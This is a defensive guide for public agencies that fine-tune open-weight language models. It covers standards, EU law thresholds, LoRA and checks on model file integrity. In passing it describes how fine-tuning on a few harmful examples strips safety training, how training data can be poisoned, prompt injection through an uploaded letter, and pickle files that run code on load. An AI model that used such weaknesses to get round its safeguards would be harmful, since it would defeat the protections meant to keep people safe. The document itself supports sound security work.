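# Secure-by-design development of AI models, and fine-tuning international models for safer use in high-stakes fields

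## What secure by design and fine-tuning mean

Secure-by-design development means treating security as a core requirement of a product from the first design decision and holding the maker responsible for the outcome. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most hospitals, ministries and banks that want a language model suited to their work fine-tune a general model that someone else built, often in another country, rather than train one from scratch. Doing so makes them partly the model's makers, so secure-by-design development concerns them too.

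Suppose a national benefits agency wants an assistant that can answer caseworkers' questions about entitlement rules and appeal procedures, in the national language and with the claimant's file open. By law, it cannot send those files abroad. It has a few engineers, a modest number of GPUs (the chips on which models train and run), and far too small a budget to build its own model. So it downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned parameters for anyone to run and modify, and trains it on the agency's manuals and past decisions. The downloaded model is the base model, and the agency is the adapting organisation. An international model is any general model, like this one, that is built in one country and used or adapted in others.

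### The burden on the maker

The phrase "secure by design" comes from ordinary software. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other US and foreign agencies published a white paper on it. In its announcement, CISA quoted the US national cybersecurity strategy's view that "end users bear too great a burden" for reducing cyber risk. Software makers had long shipped products first and fixed the flaws later, and customers installed the fixes at their own expense.

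The agencies expanded the paper in October 2023, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* carries the text. A maker who follows it identifies the likely threats before development starts and includes protections in the design. The product should also be secure by default, meaning safe as delivered, at no extra charge, the way new cars come with seat belts. Above all, the maker is responsible for the customer's security outcome, which demands more than making an effort. The agencies also want makers to be open about flaws and senior executives to take charge of security. They concede that such products will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop.

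In one of their examples, a product fails to check what users type into it, and an attacker gets through. The maker repairs only that one spot. Attackers then find other paths through the code with the same flaw, because the maker never removed that whole class of flaw from the code.

The October text also applies to makers of AI models, though some practices may need modification. Claire W explains in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that international guidelines of November 2023 extend the idea to anyone who builds an AI system on top of other people's tools. That includes the benefits agency, which the principle used to protect as a customer but which became responsible for security itself by training a model.

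### What is different about a model

Engineers can rework code to remove a class of flaw only if they can read the code. A language model has some ordinary code around it, but its behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit the data. The weights contain no line of code that forbids disclosing a neighbour's file. The model only tends not to disclose it because the developer trained it on examples, and the developer can check that tendency only by testing the model. Nobody can currently tell from the weights everything the model will do.

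The tendency can also change with further training, even a very small run or one that has nothing to do with security, because every run changes the model's weights. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that in early experiments, training on ten harmful examples, at a computing cost of $0.20, overrode many of the safeguards in the models it tested. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If the agency trains the foreign developer's base model for even an afternoon, the developer's tests, however thorough, no longer cover the model that the agency runs.

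### Security and safety

"Safety" and "security" overlap in everyday use, and some languages have one word for both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates them by intention, defining safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate attack. For a trained model, it is convenient to define them slightly differently, with security as protection against an adversary and safety as the absence of harmful behaviour, whoever or whatever prompts it. Under these definitions, a model that gives a caseworker the wrong appeal deadline has a safety problem even though no attacker is involved. If a thief copies the agency's training data, that is a security problem even if the model behaves perfectly.

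Security and safety failures can cause each other. Suppose the assistant has learned never to give one claimant's details to another. Someone with access to a poorly secured training folder adds a dozen examples in which it does, and the next training run removes the rule. Even if the folder had been secure, the agency's own harmless-looking training on past decisions could have weakened the rule. An intruder with a stolen password to an ordinary account could then get other people's files by asking the assistant for them. An organisation that adapts a model can easily miss both problems if it assigns security to its IT department and safety to its data scientists.

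### How a model gets its behaviour

Developers train a general assistant in stages, and it matters for everything later which stage produced what.

1. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result can continue any text plausibly but does not yet act as an assistant.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model requests together with good answers, and the model learns to produce answers of that sort.
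3. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A related method drops the comparison and uses a score: OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a programmable grader that rates each answer, after which high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. It is less a separate technique than a choice of content, since it mostly uses the methods of the two previous stages on examples about harm.

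The stages of training differ hugely in size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments by researchers who include developers of two national models, lists the published figures. The developers of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, used 10 trillion tokens in pretraining, more than a thousand times the 8 billion they used in supervised fine-tuning, and then 850,000 preference pairs. Such a model learns nearly everything it knows about the world in pretraining, and how to respond to users from a much smaller amount of training at the end. This makes it less surprising that a little more training can disturb the way it responds.

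A base model, meaning the model an adaptation starts from, may come from any of these stages. Many developers publish both the bare pretrained model and the finished assistant. An agency that starts from the bare model has to supply all the safety training itself, while one that starts from the assistant inherits the developer's safety training and has to avoid damaging it.

### Ways to adapt a model

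The simplest method is prompting, where the agency attaches instructions to every request, for instance to cite the paragraph of the statute and to send doubtful cases to a supervisor. The next is retrieval, where a search system finds relevant passages in the agency's own documents and adds them to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights. With retrieval, the agency only has to replace a document when the law changes. Lu and colleagues report that SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way while keeping the sensitive data in its private database. For an assistant that mainly looks things up, retrieval may well be enough, and agencies should probably try it first.

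Fine-tuning comes in when the agency wants the model itself to behave differently, say in how it reasons through an entitlement or how well it writes the national language. It need not take much data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at ten examples, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and advises customers to build their tests before they train anything. (Ten is also the number of harmful examples that sufficed in the Stanford experiment.)

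Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computing. The common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, starts from the hypothesis that the change a matrix needs during adaptation is simple enough to express as the product of two thin matrices:

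W' = W + BA

W is the original matrix, which stays frozen, and W' is the matrix the adapted model uses. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The adapting organisation chooses a small value for r, which is called the rank. A reduces the incoming list of numbers to r numbers, B expands these to d_out numbers, and the result is added to W's output as a correction. (In practice, a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.) Training adjusts only A and B, so the number of trained parameters falls from d_in × d_out to r × (d_in + d_out), as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out.

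Full fine-tuning of one 4096 × 4096 matrix trains 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or just under 0.8 per cent as many. The saving is the same for every matrix of that size to which the agency applies LoRA.

After training, the agency can add BA to W once, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. It can also keep A and B in a separate small file, which helps with security because removing the file restores the base model exactly. Freezing the original weights preserves the original file, but it guarantees nothing about the adapted model's behaviour, because the adapted model computes with W', which differs from W.

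The most demanding way to adapt a model, short of training a new one from scratch, is continued pretraining, in which an organisation trains an existing model on large amounts of raw text from a field or region before teaching it to act as an assistant. The team behind SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta on another 200 billion tokens. It then trained the model on 12.3 million pairs of instructions and answers in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages.

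### Through a provider's service or on downloaded weights

An organisation can fine-tune a model by uploading its examples to a provider, which trains and runs the model on its own machines, or by downloading the weights and training and running the model itself. Both options were widely available at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as offering fine-tuning of some models as a service, and Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models.

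When a model runs as a service, the operator handles the customer's data. Microsoft promises customers of its Foundry service that their prompts and training data do not go to OpenAI or other model providers, and that nobody trains general models on them without permission. However, its abuse monitoring may select a sample of suspicious prompts and answers for review, first by software and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. Under the "Global" option, Microsoft may process prompts in any region where it runs the model, although stored data stay in the region the customer chose. The benefits agency would have to rule that option out, and its lawyers might still object to a foreign operator that is subject to foreign courts. If the agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no outside party needs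 to see its data.

The provider also decides how long the adapted model stays available, because a service customer can call the model but normally doesn't get the weights. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded file in this way. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it stopped new training jobs for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop them for the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. A hospital or ministry that spent a year validating such a model will then have to validate a replacement, on a schedule set by OpenAI.

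The service has the advantage in filtering. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for an earlier generation of models, describes two screens. The first checks the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar block, applied category by category, and tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. Customers should do so because these screens look for general kinds of harm, and a model that politely misstates a drug dose or an appeal deadline would pass. The fixed thresholds could also block legitimate work, such as a child-protection office's attempt to train a model on case files that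 are full of violence.

Downloaded weights have no such checks unless the organisation adapting them adds them. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the published weights it listed, so nothing in those files makes the safety training harder to remove, deliberately or accidentally, through further training.

Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a vendor installs a private copy of a closed model inside a government-approved cloud, or a government licenses a closed base model and trains it further in its own secure environment. But if an agency has a strict data rule and no such offer, using downloaded weights is often the only way to comply. The agency must then do the screening, testing and monitoring that the provider would have done.

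### Why governments adapt instead of building or buying

Buying access is the fastest route and needs almost no hardware. A government seems to have little reason to do anything else when a task is not sensitive and global companies already serve the language well. Lu and colleagues note that governments with their own models still use commercial ones for such work.

Building a model from scratch gives the most control, but few can afford the computing it takes. Apertus, the Swiss national model, took about 6 million GPU hours for its 70-billion-parameter version, on a publicly funded supercomputer that the country already had. The SEA-LION adaptation of a model of the same size took about 76,000, roughly one eightieth. The comparison is rough, since the chips differ and such figures often cover only the final training run. It also leaves out the millions of GPU hours Meta had already used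 to train the base model, work that adapting reuses.

Singapore's own path shows the trade-off well. The SEA-LION team trained its first, small models from scratch, partly because the licence of the first Llama model forbade commercial use. Once better open models appeared under looser licences, the team switched to adapting them. Full pretraining at the new scale had become impractical for a government team that could use only legally sourced data, and the open models still lacked coverage of languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. (Singapore also has Phoenix, a model trained to handle its policies and legal documents.)

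A model can handle a country's language and still get its political culture wrong. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes a $7.4 million project that Taiwan started in 2023 to adapt Llama models with Taiwanese government and media data, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. When a separate model from Taiwan's national academy was asked for the date of National Day, it answered October 1, which is China's National Day. Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed to the error.

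Control over data matters most in fields like medicine. In Sweden, the Halland Hospital Group has tested the national model GPT-SW3 on tasks such as summarising patient records. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) report in *Sovereign Large Language Models* that the group's strategic director stressed the value of complete control over the model.

Another concern is losing access to a model. Australia's national science agency warned, in a report that Chavez quotes, that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is a mild commercial example. A model on an agency's own machines also keeps running when the network is down or the provider is under attack, which matters a lot in an emergency service.

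Adapting a base model does not reveal how it was trained. Lu and colleagues point out that most models described as open source are only open-weight, and that their developers do not fully disclose the training data or process. The benefits agency can therefore change every weight in its model without being able to find out how the original weights were produced.

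## What the security standards and the law ask of developers and modifiers

Security agencies and standards bodies have published detailed but voluntary requirements for anyone who builds or changes an AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes a model heavily enough becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The voluntary requirements began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published in November 2023 with partners in 16 other countries. The guidelines divide a system's life into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The provider has the main responsibility at every stage, because users can rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove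 a risk should tell users what they are accepting.

Two of the recommendations matter especially to an organisation that downloads a model. The agencies want it to handle imported weights as untrusted third-party code, scanning the files and opening them in isolation, because a malicious file can run commands on the machine that loads it. They also want providers to treat major updates like new versions, because changing the data, the model or the prompts can affect how the system behaves.

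In January 2025 the British government turned this advice into numbered provisions in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Although voluntary, the code separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It also adds a fifth phase, end of life. The final code has 13 principles, one more than the draft on which the responsible ministry, DSIT, had consulted. The consultation received 123 responses, 80 per cent of them in favour of the plan.

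The government intended the code as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 900 members. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) follow the British code almost word for word, so the main change is in their status. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Organisations still don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

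| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties |
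| Secure maintenance | 11. Issue updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

### The provisions that bear on adaptation

ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, so the benefits agency from the previous section is a developer. It is also a system operator, because it runs the model, and a data custodian, because it controls the training data. When several companies share a project, they divide the work according to these roles, but the agency has all three roles.

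The agency must first do threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system and how, and must revisit it whenever someone introduces or changes a setting. ETSI recommends covering attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The agency must also manage the risk from functions it does not need. For example, if the base model can read images but caseworkers only type text, image input gives attackers an extra way in.

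The agency needs an inventory of its assets and of how they depend on each other, with version control. It should be able to restore a known good state after an attack. LoRA makes that fairly easy if the agency dates and keeps the small file from each training run.

The supply-chain provisions are harder to satisfy. Anyone who uses or adapts a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share the justification with users. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as an example of a justification. Most open-weight developers disclose so little that the agency will probably have to write such a justification for almost any base model it picks. It must also re-run evaluations on the model before using it, so it cannot rely on the developer's published scores. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers fit open-source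 models less well.

The agency must do its own training in a separate environment with tightly limited access. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments, so leaving a copy of past decisions on the caseworkers' live server would break the rule. The agency must keep an audit trail of how it designed the system and what it did to its models, datasets and prompts. If it used public data, it must record where the data came from and how it obtained and used it, and ETSI recommends also noting the web address and collection date. ETSI explains that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and that without these records nobody can tell whether a reported attack affected a given model. A developer that passes model files to others must also publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the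 file.

The developer must assess every model's security before releasing it, and the operator must test the system before deploying it. Both should use independent testers. The developer should also check whether anyone could reconstruct the training data from the model's answers.

The weakest provision covers further training. ETSI says only that developers *should* treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it does not define "major". Stanford HAI reported experiments in which ten harmful examples were enough to override many of a model's safeguards, yet an engineer used to ordinary software might well consider an afternoon of fine-tuning on a few hundred new decisions minor. An agency that wants the provision to be effective should define any change to the weights as major, so that it triggers the full set of tests.

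These documents also cover only security. The NCSC and CISA guidelines do not cover tests of safety and fairness, and ETSI treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. An agency could therefore meet every provision and still run an unsafe assistant.

### What NIST offers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, one finished and one still in progress.

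*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a finished supplement to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It explicitly covers fine-tuning but not deployment or operation. It rates each task as high, medium or low priority. Protecting fine-tuning data and model weights from unauthorised changes is a high priority, and the supplement recommends storing the two separately so that an intruder who reaches one does not automatically reach the other.

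They also recommend that an organisation track which of its models were trained on sensitive data, then decide whether to restrict each one to people who may already see that data. This would suit the benefits agency well. If the agency trains a model on unredacted decisions from every regional office, a caseworker in one region could conceivably extract details of another region's cases from the model. The agency would have to limit access to the model or redact the decisions before training.

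Booth and colleagues call their document a starting point and "not a checklist". They expect organisations to drop tasks that do not apply and, when several parties share the work, to agree in writing who does each remaining task.

The unfinished project is more prescriptive. US federal agencies use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. NIST started the AI overlays in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST adopted the current name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order directed federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still cover the same subject.

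NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language-model assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single AI agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems

Only the overlay on predictive AI has a substantial public text, an annotated outline from January 2026. Predictive AI means models that classify or forecast, and NIST (2026) uses two examples, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. The benefits agency's assistant would fall under the generative AI overlay, which comes later in the series. NIST had planned to release a public draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, but in late October the January outline was still the newest text listed on the project page. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow.

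Even so, the outline goes further than ETSI on when to check a model again. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it extends the usual impact analysis to cover them. It proposes scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its training pipeline, and at regular intervals. Here too, "significant" is undefined. NIST also expects each organisation to choose its own quality metrics and not to deploy a model that misses them.

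### A threat model for the benefits agency

A threat model for the agency's fine-tuning project can fit on a page. The agency lists what it needs to protect, then asks who might attack each item, how they would reach it, and which single control would do the most to stop them.

| Asset | Adversary | Point of entry | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model file | Someone who uploads a tampered copy under a familiar name | The download | Compare the file's hash or signature with the developer's, and open it first on an isolated machine |
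| Training examples | An insider who wants certain claims approved | The shared folder where staff collect past decisions | Let two named people approve each version, and train only on a version whose hash matches the approved one |
| Personal details in past decisions | A user who coaxes the model into repeating what it learned | Ordinary questions to the assistant | Remove names, numbers and addresses before training |
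| Adapted weights | A thief who wants to study the model or extract data from it | The training server or its backups | Encrypt the files and give access only to the service that runs the model |
| Claimants' current files | An outsider with a caseworker's stolen password | The normal login | Have the surrounding software fetch only files assigned to that caseworker, and require a second login factor |
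| Decisions and payments | A claimant who hides instructions to the model in an uploaded letter | The text of the letter | Give the assistant no means of changing a record, so that a caseworker has to enter every decision |

The controls in the last two rows are probably the most dependable because they do not involve the weights. The agency should also train the assistant to refuse requests for other people's files, but the next training run might undo that. If the software never fetches a file that the caseworker isn't allowed to see, no prompt can make the assistant reveal it. A thief with the caseworker's password could still read the files assigned to that caseworker, so the row also includes a second login factor.

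The insider in the second row is harder to stop. Two approvers will notice a folder of invented decisions, but they could easily miss forty real ones that the insider picked because they all favour one kind of claimant. Hash checks would not catch this either, because every document would be authentic and unaltered.

Because a threat model starts with an adversary, it also misses the risk that the agency's own training could weaken the model's safety. The agency therefore needs to add that risk to the threat model as a separate entry with no adversary listed, and test for it after every training run.

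### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. An organisation that builds a model into an assistant and puts it into service in the EU may be the provider of that *system*, even if it trained nothing, but it would have to do much more to become the provider of the *model*.

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. This interpretation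 does not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on it.

Many modifiers will not know the original figure. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a fixed threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23. The fallback is a third of whichever number applies to the base model:

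- base model with systemic risk: about 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- any other general-purpose base model: about 3.3 × 10^22 operations

For an ordinary large language model, the Commission accepts a standard approximation of the computing used:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. LoRA skips some of that work, so the formula slightly overstates the compute it uses. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent.

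Take first an agency that fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, which is a generous amount of manuals and decisions:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^18

Now take a national laboratory that continues the pretraining of a 123-billion-parameter model on 1.29 trillion tokens:

6 × (123 × 10^9) × (1.29 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^23

| If the original computing is unknown | The agency, 2.4 × 10^18 | The laboratory, 9.5 × 10^23 |
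|---|---|---|
| Base model without systemic risk (3.3 × 10^22) | Below the threshold by a factor of about 14,000 | Above it by a factor of about 29 |
| Base model with systemic risk (3.3 × 10^24) | Below the threshold by a factor of about 1.4 million | Below it, at 29 per cent |

The agency is far from becoming a provider of the model, because it would have to train on nearly 700 billion tokens to reach even the lower threshold. The laboratory's position depends entirely on the base model.

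If the laboratory does know how the developer trained the original, it only has to compare token counts, because both runs involve the same number of parameters and P cancels out. The laboratory becomes a provider if its 1.29 trillion tokens are more than a third of the developer's total, that is, if the developer used fewer than 3.87 trillion. A laboratory modifying a recent base model of 123 billion parameters would quite likely stay below the threshold, since the developers of Phi-4 used 10 trillion tokens for a model a ninth of that size.

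The fallback can therefore be much stricter than the rule it replaces. The SEA-LION adaptation trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations by the same formula. That is more than twice the lower fallback, but it would exceed a third of the computing used to train the original model only if Meta had used fewer than 600 billion tokens, which is very unlikely for a model of that size. A modifier in this position has good reason to find out, or at least estimate, how much data the original developer used.

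A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must document only the changes and the new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary covering that data. A modifier based outside the EU usually needs a representative inside it as well. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and notifying the Commission. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

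Keeping the model in-house does not remove these obligations. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when an organisation uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights, a description that fits a benefits assistant well. Someone who uses an international model can also become its provider without having trained it. This happens when a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, and someone who obtained it elsewhere builds it into a system for the EU.

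Anyone can calculate whether a modification exceeds the one-third threshold, and computing is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but it is a poor proxy for how much of its safety training has survived. Someone could strip the safeguards from a model with systemic risk using far less than a millionth of the original computing. That would change the model's risk, and the Commission's underlying criterion mentions systemic risk, so in principle the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. But the Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third. In practice, the model rules therefore cover almost no fine-tuning, and the duties that apply to a hospital or ministry come from the rules on systems.

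### High-risk systems and their dates

Those rules are strictest for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Parliament and the member states postponed these duties in 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

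- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and the courts.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. An assistant that only finds the right paragraph of the statute might not fit that description, but one that suggests whether to grant a claim probably would.

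The dates are fixed and do not depend on when the technical standards meant to explain how to comply arrive. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog's overview, notes that organisations following those standards will be presumed to meet the law once the EU has published the references in its Official Journal. Until then, an agency can use ETSI's standard as preparation but should not assume that following it satisfies the Act.

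The high-risk rules apply to a system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether fine-tuning counts as such a change therefore matters a great deal to anyone who retrains a model every few months. Public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2, 2030 to bring older systems into line.

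### How the US regulates changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in more detail when a changed model needs a new assessment. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with retraining, that could mean a new submission for every update.

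In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. For each one, a protocol sets out which data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version has to pass, and how it will deliver the update. The plan also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

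A company whose model detects fractures on X-rays might, for example, commit in its plan to retrain the model on images from new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of images that is never used for training, and release it only if it misses no more fractures than the last one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission. Extending the model from fractures to tumours would need a new submission, because updates made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

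The plan works best for a narrow model with a measurable task. A general assistant answers an open-ended range of questions, so nobody can list in advance every way retraining might change its answers. The regime also covers only medical devices, so a hospital assistant that drafts appointment letters would normally fall outside it. But anyone can use the method. For example, the benefits agency could decide before its first training run which changes it expects to make and which results would stop a release.

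### Whether anyone can verify compliance

The security standards are arguably too general to verify. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it names no attacks and no acceptable failure rate. No current language model withstands all such attacks. Other provisions call for "proportionate" protections and "appropriate" measures, and two competent auditors could disagree about either. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible, said in the announcement by ETSI (2026) that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems as a result of this work. But the standard itself states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply.

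The standards are also useful because they assign responsibility and create evidence. For nearly every principle, ETSI names the parties primarily responsible, so after an incident the agency and its contractors can't each claim that the other was supposed to test the model. Many of the provisions also call for things an auditor can inspect, such as an inventory, a written justification for the agency's base model, the dates and sources of its data, and a record of its tests. Booth and colleagues want organisations to configure their tools to produce such records automatically. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, and is preparing a more prescriptive report on generative AI.

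I would not extend the reply further than that, because an audit of this kind checks the process and gives little information about the result. An agency could test its adapted model, find that it complies with half of all harmful requests, file the report correctly and still deploy the model. ETSI requires the test but sets no pass mark, and NIST's outline lets the organisation set its own.

The gap closes only if someone commits to a numerical threshold beforehand, as the FDA requires manufacturers to do. A ministry that buys an adapted model can write a threshold into the contract, such as a maximum attack success rate on a named set of harmful requests, and require the supplier to meet it again after every change to the weights.

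## Choosing a base model and checking that it has not been tampered with

The first item in the benefits agency's threat model was the base model file, because a flaw in that file carries over into everything the agency builds on it. Before training on a downloaded model, the agency needs to know whether the file is the one the developer published, whether the developer built the model honestly, and whether the model behaves acceptably. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though they are easy to confuse. A hospital can test a model thoroughly without learning whether its copy is genuine, and a ministry that has verified a signature still needs to check that the model is safe.

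| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer published? | Hashes and signatures | Whether someone stole the developer's signing key |
| Did the developer build it honestly? | Disclosed data and methods, the developer's record, backdoor scans | Hidden behaviour that nobody has found |
| Does it behave acceptably? | Tests on the agency's own tasks and against likely attacks | Behaviour on inputs unlike the tested ones |

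In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Their rule for downloads is to "establish provenance before behavior". If the agency tests a model for a month and then discovers that a stranger had repackaged it, the results apply to the repackaged version, which the stranger may have prepared to pass the tests. The companies also point out that merging, compressing or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks, so good scores would not reveal the change.

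### Hashes and signatures

Developers usually use SHA-256 to compute the hashes that ETSI wants them to publish. It turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, so the agency can check its download by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. This check depends on the published hash being genuine. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who can replace the file can replace the hash too.

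Signing removes that weakness. It works in four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash for every file in the release, including the small configuration files, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The signature is a short piece of data that nobody could feasibly have produced without that key.
3. The developer publishes the manifest, the signature and a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.
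4. The agency checks the signature with the public key, hashes each downloaded file itself, and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, it rejects the download.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It is evidence that the developer signed them only if the agency has good reason to believe that the key is the developer's. An impostor can generate a key, sign a tampered model and publish the model with the public key, and the check will succeed for anyone who uses that key. Someone who steals the developer's private key can sign a tampered model that passes the check against the developer's real public key. The signature on an old version also stays valid after the developer has found a flaw and released a replacement. A developer can also unknowingly sign a model that was trained on poisoned data.

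A developer's signature also can't verify a copy that someone else has compressed. Volunteers often compress published models so that they run on cheaper hardware, storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes nearly every number in the file, so the signature no longer matches, even if the volunteer did nothing malicious. An agency that needs a smaller version should use one that the developer made and signed, or verify the original and compress it in-house.

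If a developer has not signed its model, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk. The agency can reduce that risk somewhat by getting the hash from a second source, such as the developer's own website.

### Files that run code when loaded

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats also allow instructions. Pickle, a Python format, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. These can include calls to functions, and the file's creator can choose each function and its inputs. Loading the file therefore runs whatever its creator wrote, with the access rights of whoever opened it. Attackers have used this to hide malicious programs in model files, according to F5 Labs research reported by Help Net Security. The researchers add that an organisation should not treat a repository's own scanning as a guarantee of safety.

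The safetensors format removes the possibility by design. The file starts with a number giving the length of a header. The header lists each matrix by name, with its dimensions, its number format and its position in the file, and everything after the header is raw numbers. The format has no instruction to call a function, so the loading program has nothing to execute. (A bug in the loading program itself could still be exploitable, as with any file.)

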